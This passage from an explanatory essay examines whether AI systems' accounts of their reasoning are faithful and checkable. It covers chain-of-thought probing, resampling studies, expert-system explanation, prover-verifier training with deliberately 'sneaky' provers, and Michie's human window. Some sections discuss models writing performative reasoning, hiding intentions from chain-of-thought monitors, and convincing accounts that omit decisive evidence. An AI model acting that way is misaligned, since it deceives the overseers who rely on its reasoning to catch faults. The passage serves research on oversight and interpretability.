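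Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought may work like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

The maze experiment shows that writing a chain of thought can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't use the chain as a reader would. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in large models, because the maze models had only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were never trained on human writing. A model trained on millions of explanations, most of which fit the problems they accompany, is more likely to use words in their usual sense.

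### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked inside two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They wanted to know when each model had settled on its answer, and whether its chain of thought revealed this. They compared three methods at each point in the text:

- A probe, which is a small program that they had trained to predict the final answer from the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it runs.
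- Forced answering, in which they cut the text off and had the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, another language model that read the text so far and named the answer if the text had indicated one.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the text leaves something out. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, and they found a lot of it on MMLU, which mainly tests recall. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had been more than 90% confident of the final answer from the start.

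On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two tests, the researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose as the text went on. A value near 0 means that they rose together. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the monitor did not keep pace with the probe as well as it did for R1.

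Signs of doubt in the text partly reflected doubt inside the model. R1 wrote steps in which it reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about twice as often when the probe was less confident. In one MMLU question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the text turned to Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. But across models and tests, there was no reliable pattern in which of the two changed first.

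A probe can find information that the model is not yet using, so its success alone doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. Forced answering supports the idea that it has, since on MMLU the models could often give their final choice after very little text. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and wrote 68% less. The text it would have written after that point could all have been true, but it would have looked like deliberation to a reader when the outcome was no longer in doubt.

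### Resampling from each step

If much of a chain of thought makes no difference, a reader would like to know which steps do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this by running a model many times from the same point. Let s be the question and the text so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s,a) is the same probability once step a is in place. The difference is the advantage of the step:

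A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities, which cannot be read directly from the model, by having it continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that look equally important on the page. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which did not change the probability of its final answer. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

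With 50 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10, so a small apparent jump could easily be luck. Du and colleagues therefore looked for points where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there, and pooled the runs on either side. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

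The models were small, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used 180 competition and school mathematics problems. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps the smallest model wrote with its long-reasoning mode off and a smaller share with it on.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find these steps by reading the text. The best judge not trained for the task, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored only about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the estimates allowed. Critics, which were models trained for the task, did better on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in those responses, 55 to 60% were consequential, close to the most that the noise allowed. In responses that ended in a correct answer, only 8 to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, although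 about 72% was possible.

The gap may arise partly because the consequential step in wrong responses was often the one that stated the final answer, which a critic can learn to recognise. In correct responses it was more often the step where the model found how to solve the problem, which is the step an expert would most like to see. The judges and critics were fairly small models, and the untrained ones improved with size, so a stronger model or a mathematician might do better. The experiment does show that a reader who understands every sentence may still not know which ones mattered.

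A step with a low advantage can still be faithful and necessary. Suppose a model evaluates a logical formula correctly every time, whatever point it starts from. Each step then has an advantage of zero, even if the answer depends on it, because success was already certain. Likewise, a high probability of success at the start doesn't prove that the model has already computed the answer. Du and colleagues report that the share of responses with a good chance of success throughout rose from 24% to 61% when long reasoning was switched on, and they describe those problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But in some of those responses, the model may have needed the reasoning and carried it out reliably.

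Du and colleagues gave a model 100 stories about moral disputes, with and without a cue about who was in the wrong. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, so in the other 85% any step that mentioned the cue was inconsequential too. A chain of thought can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue and still have little effect on the answer.

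### When a model needs its chain of thought

A language model does a limited amount of computation before it writes each word or piece of a word. To solve a problem that takes more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses scratch paper. A false record should then often lead to a wrong answer. This gives some reason to expect the written reasoning to be faithful on hard problems, and less reason on easy ones.

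The evidence mostly fits. Du and colleagues cite two groups, one led by Scott Emmons and one at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Both found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Emmons's group made tasks hard enough to require a chain of thought, then tried to get models to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The models succeeded only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Du and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since responses to the hardest competition problems nearly always had at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems often had none.

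The maze models complicate this view, because learning from search records helped them even when the records were irrelevant. A model can therefore benefit from text that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The GPQA-Diamond result suggests that this usually doesn't happen when large models work on hard questions. The monitor received only the words as input, and its predictions improved along with the probe's, so the words seem to have carried much of the information the model was using.

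As a rough check, an expert can ask the model to answer similar cases immediately, with no written reasoning. If it is right nearly every time, it probably doesn't need the chain of thought, and she has less reason to treat the chain as a record of how it reached its answer. This is most likely with routine cases, where the chain may also look most convincing because every step is familiar.

### What outsiders can check in the newest models

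Most of these experiments used small models or models that anyone can download. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2026 agreed that weaknesses in such models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed an earlier critique by Apple, blaming its results on a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. But the Apple study tested whether models could solve certain puzzles, so his reply doesn't settle whether models' accounts of their reasoning are faithful.

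In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor through their chains of thought, though not perfectly, and that longer chains generally made monitoring easier. This is encouraging for catching misbehaviour, but a monitor that can spot a model cheating on a test may still be unable to tell which steps led to a diagnosis. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

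Outsiders can do little to check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. But Bubeck said the company had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it.

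The raw text might not help an expert much. Even the smallest model that Du and colleagues tested wrote hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, with long reasoning switched on. A person or program has to choose which steps to show a clinician who has ten minutes to spare. A summary based on the text alone may well leave out the step that produced the answer.

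## The view that an account may be rebuilt so that a reader can check it

Some people accept a rebuilt account of an AI system's reasoning if it justifies the solution in a way its reader can check, even if the system found the solution by another route. They see nothing wrong with cutting a thousand steps of reasoning down to a page for a busy clinician, which already means rebuilding the account. Mathematicians usually publish rebuilt accounts too, since a printed proof leaves out the false starts.

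### The line of reasoning and the line of explanation

Researchers worked out this view for expert systems, most of which explained their results as MYCIN did, by printing parts of the record of rules they had tried. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1989) objected that such a record suits engineers looking for a rule that misfired far better than it suits users deciding whether to accept a result. They argued that an effective explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning and add knowledge of the subject that is not in the record. They developed the idea at length in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

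*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) calls what the system did its line of reasoning and what the reader receives the line of explanation. In older designs, the line of explanation was a trimmed or tidied copy of the line of reasoning. In Wick and Thompson's model, a separate process takes some elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using any other knowledge available to it. Composing the explanation is therefore a separate problem, and Wick and Thompson wanted the explaining program to be able to solve the original problem too.

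Suppose a program finds that 2 to the power 90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, and concludes that 91 is not prime. Its reasoning is a series of multiplications and remainders, and a user who doesn't know Fermat's little theorem won't see why they support the conclusion. An explaining program could keep only the conclusion, search for a factor, and print "7 times 13 is 91". This explanation shares no steps with the original reasoning, and finding it takes new work because the remainder test doesn't reveal any factors.

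Rebuilding an account so that a reader can check it can be harder than solving the original problem. A computer can run the remainder test on a number with several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of every such number. When the factors can't be found, a user who can't follow the theorem may have to trust the program, because there is no simpler account to give her.

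Wick defends rebuilding an account by comparing it with how human experts explain their work. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, so when they explain it, they fill the gaps from textbooks and other knowledge. He suggests that the freedom to do this may be one reason human explanations are so good. The physicians whom Clancey's group questioned are a partial counterexample, since they often couldn't justify the rules they followed.

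Rebuilding may also expose mistakes. Wick imagines a system that uses other knowledge to try to justify a rule it has learned from experience. The attempt might turn up exceptions that the learning process missed. He also suggests that a system could become more confident in a hypothesis if several different methods support it. Both benefits require that the explaining program sometimes fail to find a justification, because if it can always produce one, its success is no evidence that the rule is good.

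Specialists took some time to accept the idea. Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was a primary task for an expert system, and says that most participants supported the view by 1993. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied the approach to manufacturing. Participants at the 1993 workshop still saw a use for the record of actual steps, mainly for questions such as why the system did not reach some other conclusion.

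### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

An explaining program can supply a missing justification only if the knowledge exists somewhere. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did not include the reason for it, and William Swartout faced the same problem with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from a group at MIT and Tufts that adjusted doses of the drug digitalis for heart patients. It did this very well, according to the introduction to Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. But programs of this kind could not justify what they did, because their programmers had needed the reasons only while writing the code and had left them out of it.

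Swartout's (1983) solution in *XPLAIN* was to have another program write the code and record the reasons for it. This automatic programmer used a domain model, which held facts about the subject, and domain principles, which prescribed what to do. It refined an abstract goal into more and more specific ones until it had a working program. XPLAIN stored the whole structure of refinements, so it could later trace a piece of code back to the facts and principles behind it.

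Suppose the domain model includes the fact that low potassium makes digitalis more dangerous to the heart. One of the principles is to reduce the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. The automatic programmer combines the two and writes an instruction to check the patient's potassium and reduce the digitalis dose if the potassium is low. A doctor who asks why the program needs the potassium level can get the medical reason, whereas MYCIN could only have shown her the rule.

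Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and reported superior explanations. They accurately recorded why the code was there and, unlike Clancey's "post-hoc design rationales", did not have to be worked out afterwards. But they did not record how the finished program reached a decision about a particular patient, because it could set the dose without using them. Wick calls the explanations excellent but thinks the information best suits the engineers who build such systems, so someone would still have to turn it into an explanation for a doctor.

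XPLAIN also depended on people writing down the facts and principles in advance. Developers of language models don't do this, since a model learns most of its information from training text. More recent researchers have therefore tried to get checkable accounts by changing what training rewards.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They deliberately ignored how the model had reasoned. They call a model's solutions legible if readers accept the correct ones but not wrong ones that look similar.

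They call the model that writes solutions the prover, and the model that scores them the verifier. Ideally, the pair would meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness here is a property of the verifier, not of an argument. Neural networks can't be expected to meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed to come close.

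A developer who simply rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier might get no more than plausible text, since the prover could learn whatever errors the verifier tends to miss. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also trained the prover to produce such errors on purpose, and used them to improve the verifier. The task was a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, which they enlarged with 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. They used half of the problems to train the prover and half to train the verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover had taken about a thousand times as much computing power to train. Each round went as follows:

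1. Collect equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and train the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning, with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, return both models to their starting state, and repeat.

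An error that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next, so the sneaky prover has to produce a different error. In the first round, a solution could fool the verifier even if it added 45 and 90 to make 110 and then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. By a later round, the errors were harder to spot. One problem involved painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover set up the division correctly but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its solution called for four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps followed correctly from that mistake.

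### How the rewards work

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution. Let q be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role, meaning that it is correct from a helpful prover or wrong from a sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues require the reward r(v, q) to satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A prover must always get a higher reward for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, a more convincing one must get a higher reward. Suppose the verifier commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can, and the game is at an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing. The researchers prove that the verifier and helpful prover then meet both completeness and soundness, and that any pair that meets both can be part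 of such an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

In practice, the reward that worked best broke the first condition. Let d be the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If d is positive, the reward is d for a solution that suits the role and −d for one that doesn't. Otherwise the reward is −1, whatever the solution. A helpful prover might receive these rewards:

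| Solution | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than a wrong but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training worked better that way. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but fooling the verifier did not get steadily harder for the sneaky prover. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find the errors.

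As with other training on final answers, neither reward directly requires good reasoning. Most mistakes in a short arithmetic problem will change the answer, though. A mistake is less likely to change the answer when it is a yes or no.

### The test with human judges

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. To limit practice effects and fatigue, the researchers did not tell them whether they had judged correctly and had them work for at most four hours. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

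The comparison included a prover rewarded only for correct answers. As training went on, it began to solve each question in several ways, and its text became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to be able to check.

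The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, the contractors judged them about as accurately as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved considerably more problems. The training used no human ratings of the text, so a small language model had served as a workable substitute for a human reader.

The evidence that people find the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the result. In the same pilot, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, and not for correctness, did not make its solutions significantly easier for people to judge.

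The verifier also had to be the right size. When it was trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover wrote rambling nonsense about introducing useful notation. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

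The contractors were judging school arithmetic, which most of them could presumably have done with a little more time. An expert checking a result she could not have found alone has a different task, and the experiment is only indirect evidence that the method would help her.

### The legibility tax

The solutions that people could check came at a cost. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy from training as the prover that was rewarded for correct answers alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax:

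legibility tax = accuracy when trained only to be correct − accuracy when also trained to be checkable

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies in the OpenAI experiment as 80% and 60%. With a drop of 20 percentage points, a user would get a wrong answer to one more problem in every five, which is a large loss in exchange for clearer working. DeepSeek's R1 lost much less accuracy when its developers rewarded it for keeping to one language.

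Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might be unnecessarily high because the prover used its chain of thought to find the answer and the reader had to check that same text. They suggested letting one model reason without having to be legible and training another to turn its reasoning into a legible justification. They also suggested this for safety, since training that puts pressure on a model's chain of thought might teach the model to hide its intentions.

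Kim and Lee built such a system at KAIST, a university in South Korea. They first trained a solver to get correct answers and then stopped changing it. A translator received the problem and the solver's solution, and learned to write a version that the verifier would find convincing while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator learned to argue for wrong answers. It was given the correct answer so that it would know what to avoid. The solver and translators had 7 billion parameters each, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

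| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax fell from 34.7 percentage points to 0.1 with the translator, but some of that difference may have another cause. Kim and Lee point out that the model in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which could have lowered its accuracy.

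The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so its accuracy is unsurprising. It matters more whether its text was easier to check. Kim and Lee found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round. But they did not test the translations on people.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver. The translator may replace every step, so a faithful translation need not show how the solver reached that answer. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to keep those answers too. The researchers acknowledge in their proof that the honest translator has the same task as the sneaky one in these cases. Their training reward discourages the most convincing accounts of wrong answers, but it penalises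 unconvincing ones more. Readers therefore still need to be able to catch a well-written argument for a wrong answer, and the accuracy figures don't measure whether they can.

### Measuring legibility

Testing every new model on human readers would be slow, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Emmons and colleagues used a language model as a grader and checked it by damaging good chains of thought. The legibility score fell sharply when they encoded the text or translated it into an invented language, and the coverage score fell when they removed important steps. They then graded undamaged chains from five models on difficult problems the models had solved, and all five scored above 95% on both scales.

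Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead measured whether a weaker model could use the reasoning. They cut a strong model's chain of thought at many points, gave a weak model the text up to each cut, and let it finish the problem. They call the weak model's average accuracy over all the cuts "transfer utility". Suppose the weak model is right 30% of the time after reading a quarter of the text, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it. The transfer utility is then 60%. If the text didn't help until the end, and the figures were 30%, 30%, 30% and 90%, it would be 45%.

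The study covered 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. The two main weak models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. More accurate models tended to write less useful chains, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS 120B, came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2 came first and was also among the most accurate, so a model can do well on both. Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether some chains scored well because they revealed the answer early, and the ranking stayed broadly the same when they left out every piece of text that already contained the answer.

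GPT-OSS 120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage in the study by Emmons and colleagues. The results are compatible because the intended readers were so different. The grader judged whether someone with the asker's expertise could follow the text. A physicist can fill in a missing step that a model with 1 billion parameters could not, so a legibility score means little without a description of the reader.

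Roytburg and colleagues next asked weak models to judge whether chains of thought were correct, after a larger model had inserted mistakes into some of them. In mathematics, chains from models with high transfer utility led to fewer false alarms. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of rejected chains that were wrong was 0.90, and 0.84 after the researchers controlled for length. On the science questions, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after they controlled for length. The researchers think this is because a weak model can redo a line of arithmetic but can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know.

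These substitutes may also miss what helps a person. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained models on several kinds of reasoning text, including DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought and summaries of them, and asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. The models did best after training on the raw chains, which people rated the least interpretable. This result supports writing a separate account for the reader. However, the ratings measure only how clear people found the text, whereas the OpenAI contractors had to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

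### Whether a rebuilt account can hide the real grounds

People who want a faithful record object that a rebuilt account can hide what decided the answer. Kirchner and colleagues compare legible solutions to the written opinions that courts have to publish, but a judge who decided a case out of prejudice may be able to write a clear opinion that cites only the law.

The objection is weak when the account is a complete certificate, such as the factors of 91 or a correct proof, because no further fact can make its conclusion false. In chess, an account of a forced mate is complete if it gives a winning answer to every possible reply. A reader who needs only that result can rely on her own check.

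A diagnosis is different because further evidence can overturn it. Suppose that 20% of patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a particular disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. A patient has one finding that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and another that is twice as common. If the findings are independent within each group, the doctor can multiply the odds:

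(1/4) × 3 × 2 = 6/4, or a probability of 60%

The patient also has a third finding, which is six times as common in people without the disease:

(1/4) × 3 × 2 × (1/6) = 1/4, or a probability of 20%

An account that mentions only the first two findings makes the disease look more likely than not. Both findings are real and the arithmetic is right, so a doctor who checks every line will find no mistake. To judge whether important evidence was left out, she has to look at the rest of the patient's record or have some other reason to trust whoever chose the evidence.

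Prover-verifier training would not easily solve this. In a school word problem, all the relevant facts are in the few lines of the question, which the verifier reads along with the solution, so it can learn to detect when a solution ignores one. But a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, and a system might have relied on something the reader would not think to look for, such as which machine took the scan.

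The training also requires known answers. A developer could get these from diagnoses that later tests confirmed, or from forecasts of events that have since happened. The verifier might then learn which accounts tend to accompany correct answers. For a new patient, this would be evidence from a track record, much like the evidence reliabilists ask for, and the doctor still wouldn't know what the account had left out. Kirchner and colleagues add that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

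A forecast has the same weakness as a diagnosis, and its reader usually can't check the conclusion until it is too late to act on it. An account of why a company will fail may list falling sales and rising debt but leave out a new contract that would cover both. An analyst can ask for the strongest evidence on the other side, or have a second system argue from the same documents that the company will survive. Either step makes her more likely to learn about the contract, if the documents mention it. Experiments with such debates have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite one in which debate did not help people with little time, and another in which it worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

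Many accounts that experts receive contain both kinds of claim. A system that recommends a drug may also calculate the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function. A doctor can check the dose against the published formula, no matter how the system arrived at it. But to judge the choice of drug, she needs to know which of the patient's details the system used.

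## The view that an account must use concepts an expert can think with

Some researchers think an account should give an expert ideas she can apply herself, as a good chess coach does by telling a player to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. A reader can check an account completely and be no better prepared for the next case. For example, the factors 7 and 13 show that 91 is not prime, but they don't help anyone decide whether 97 is. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, was arguing for this view in the 1970s. His best-known example was a chess ending that a computer defended perfectly and nobody could explain.

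### The endgame table at Toronto

In the chess ending with king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen can force a win from all but a few special starting positions. Masters can normally win it against any human opponent. By 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had worked out the best play for both sides in every position of this ending and stored it in a table of about 4 million entries. To defend with the rook, his program looked up each position in the table and played the stored move.

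At a computing conference in Toronto that year, the International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day tried many times to demonstrate the win against Thompson's table and, to their embarrassment, could not. Berliner was a former world correspondence champion, and Day was the champion of Canada. According to Michie, whom van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they then wanted to ask the program for the key ideas behind its defence. Neither the program nor Thompson could answer. The table contained moves but no goals or themes, and Michie wrote that the program had "no conceptual interface".

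Thompson's program met most of the other demands people make of an AI system. It was perfectly reliable, and it was easy to give a faithful account of any move, since the program had looked up the position in the table and played the move listed. But the masters already knew the moves, which had just ruined their winning chances. They wanted to know what the moves had in common so they could plan against the next one.

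### The human window

Michie compared the table with a program at the opposite extreme, which contains only the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. A person can easily understand this program and check that it is correct, but she can't carry it out, because after a few moves there are too many possibilities to hold in her head. The table, printed like a telephone directory, would let anyone play the ending perfectly, but its entries contain no reasons, and some of the moves may look wrong even to a master.

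Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program between these extremes. For the first, a programmer starts with the table, collects all the positions that share a best move, and uses machine learning to find features that identify them. This replaces millions of entries with a smaller set of rules that each recommend a move when certain features are present. For the second, a chess expert divides the ending into stages and gives each one a goal, so the program only has to search as far as the next goal.

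Dividing the ending into stages saves a great deal of work, because the number of lines grows exponentially with their length. If each player always has 8 moves to choose from, a search 30 moves deep, counting both players' moves, has

8³⁰ ≈ 10²⁷ lines

Ten stages of 3 moves each have

10 × 8³ = 5,120 lines

This is still a lot for a person, but a player who knows the goal of a stage can dismiss most of its 512 lines at a glance.

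| Program for queen against rook | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of about 4 million positions | No, it gives no reasons | Yes, by looking up each position |
| Rules of chess and a full search | Yes | No, except very near the end |
| Rules that match features to moves | Yes, if the features mean something to a player | Yes, if there are few enough rules |
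| Stages with goals and short searches | Yes | Yes, if the stages are few and short |

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. He wanted designers to find out whether a task has a human window and, if so, to build their program within it. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) treats intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, in addition to making information more accurate, plentiful or cheap.

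A program in the window can give faithful accounts by displaying its own steps, as MYCIN did. But Michie wanted reasons as well as readable rules. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children gives no reason, so by his standard it has the same fault as an entry in Thompson's table.

Van Emden and Vellino also suggest that programs in the middle range may be the cheapest. A table needs a lot of memory and little computation, while a full search needs little memory and a lot of computation, so a mixture is usually cheapest for someone who has to pay for both. The mixtures they consider for this ending use recognisable chess ideas. They acknowledge that their argument assumes an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole table. The argument also doesn't show that a person could follow the cheapest program. Programs that play the full game at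 grandmaster strength also have to economise on memory and computation, and van Emden and Vellino knew of none that could explain its moves.

### The rolling mill

Michie's concern went beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheet. Each slab passed through a series of rollers that made it progressively thinner, so each roller had to run faster than the one before. If the speeds were wrong, the line could stop, at great expense.

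People originally controlled the speeds, but Hoogovens was not satisfied with the results. The job seemed ideal for a computer because accurate mathematical models of the process existed. When the computer's performance was also unsatisfactory, the company brought the operators back to supervise it and let them override it if they suspected a malfunction.

The operators could not understand what the line was doing under computer control. They were tempted to intervene when the computer was working with exactly the accuracy the company wanted. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have. Michie blamed the design. He argued that if programmers think only about performance, human experts probably won't be able to follow the resulting program, and so can't supervise it. He thought the same danger existed in air-traffic control, medical diagnosis and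 nuclear power stations.

This is a single case, which van Emden and Vellino retell from a 1977 magazine article, and it isn't compared with a mill that used a more intelligible program. It makes Michie's diagnosis credible but doesn't rule out others. The operators might have managed with a display of the computer's target speeds and a warning when the rollers departed from them. Such a display would give them concepts they could use while leaving the control program outside the human window. A supervisor needs to be able to tell normal behaviour from a fault, which may take much less understanding than running the mill herself.

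### Testing whether people learn from the machine

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, each more demanding than the last:

- Under the weak criterion, a program has to use examples to improve its performance on new cases.
- Under the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of rules.
- Under the ultra-strong criterion, people must also be able to use what it expresses, so that they perform the task better after studying it.

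The ultra-strong criterion turns a vague demand for understanding into something researchers can measure. It also makes an expert's opinion of an explanation less important, since an explanation can meet her standards without helping her with a new case.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion in 2018, using programs that learn definitions in formal logic. One such definition might be that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of a parent of Y. Participants could not work out the relation used in the experiment from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition that a program had learned.

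Muggleton's group also found that people's understanding of a definition depended on its complexity and on the names of the concepts in it. A learning program may invent an intermediate concept and give it an arbitrary label. For example, it might define a grandparent using "p1" in place of "parent". The logic is the same with either word, but a reader who sees "parent" can use what she already knows about families.

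In 2021 Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues reported that an explanation can also make people worse at a task. They taught people a simple two-player game, giving some of them rules from a program that had learned it. They predicted that rules would help only if they were simple enough to learn and took less mental effort to apply than working the problem out unaided, two conditions that closely resemble the two sides of Michie's window. People who studied rules that met both conditions did significantly better than people who learned on their own, while people who studied rules that did not meet them did significantly worse, even though those rules were also correct.

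However, small logical relations and simple games are very different from expert work, and none of the participants in these experiments was already one of the world's leading experts in the task.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to teach some of the world's best chess players new ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published a revised version in the journal PNAS in 2025.

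AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the network computes numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector, a list of weights with one for each activation in a particular layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, which is called taking the dot product, gives a score for how strongly a position exhibits the concept.

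To find a concept, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with one that its search had rated lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the other. The method looks for the vector v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

as small as possible, on condition that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Keeping the sum small forces most of the weights to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. A vector of all zeros would trivially meet the condition, so the search has to exclude it. In a toy network with three activations, the chosen continuation might give (3, 1, 2) and the other (1, 1, 4). The vector (1, 0, 0) then scores them 3 and 1, so the first activation is a candidate for something that AlphaZero's play tends to increase. For something its play tends to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

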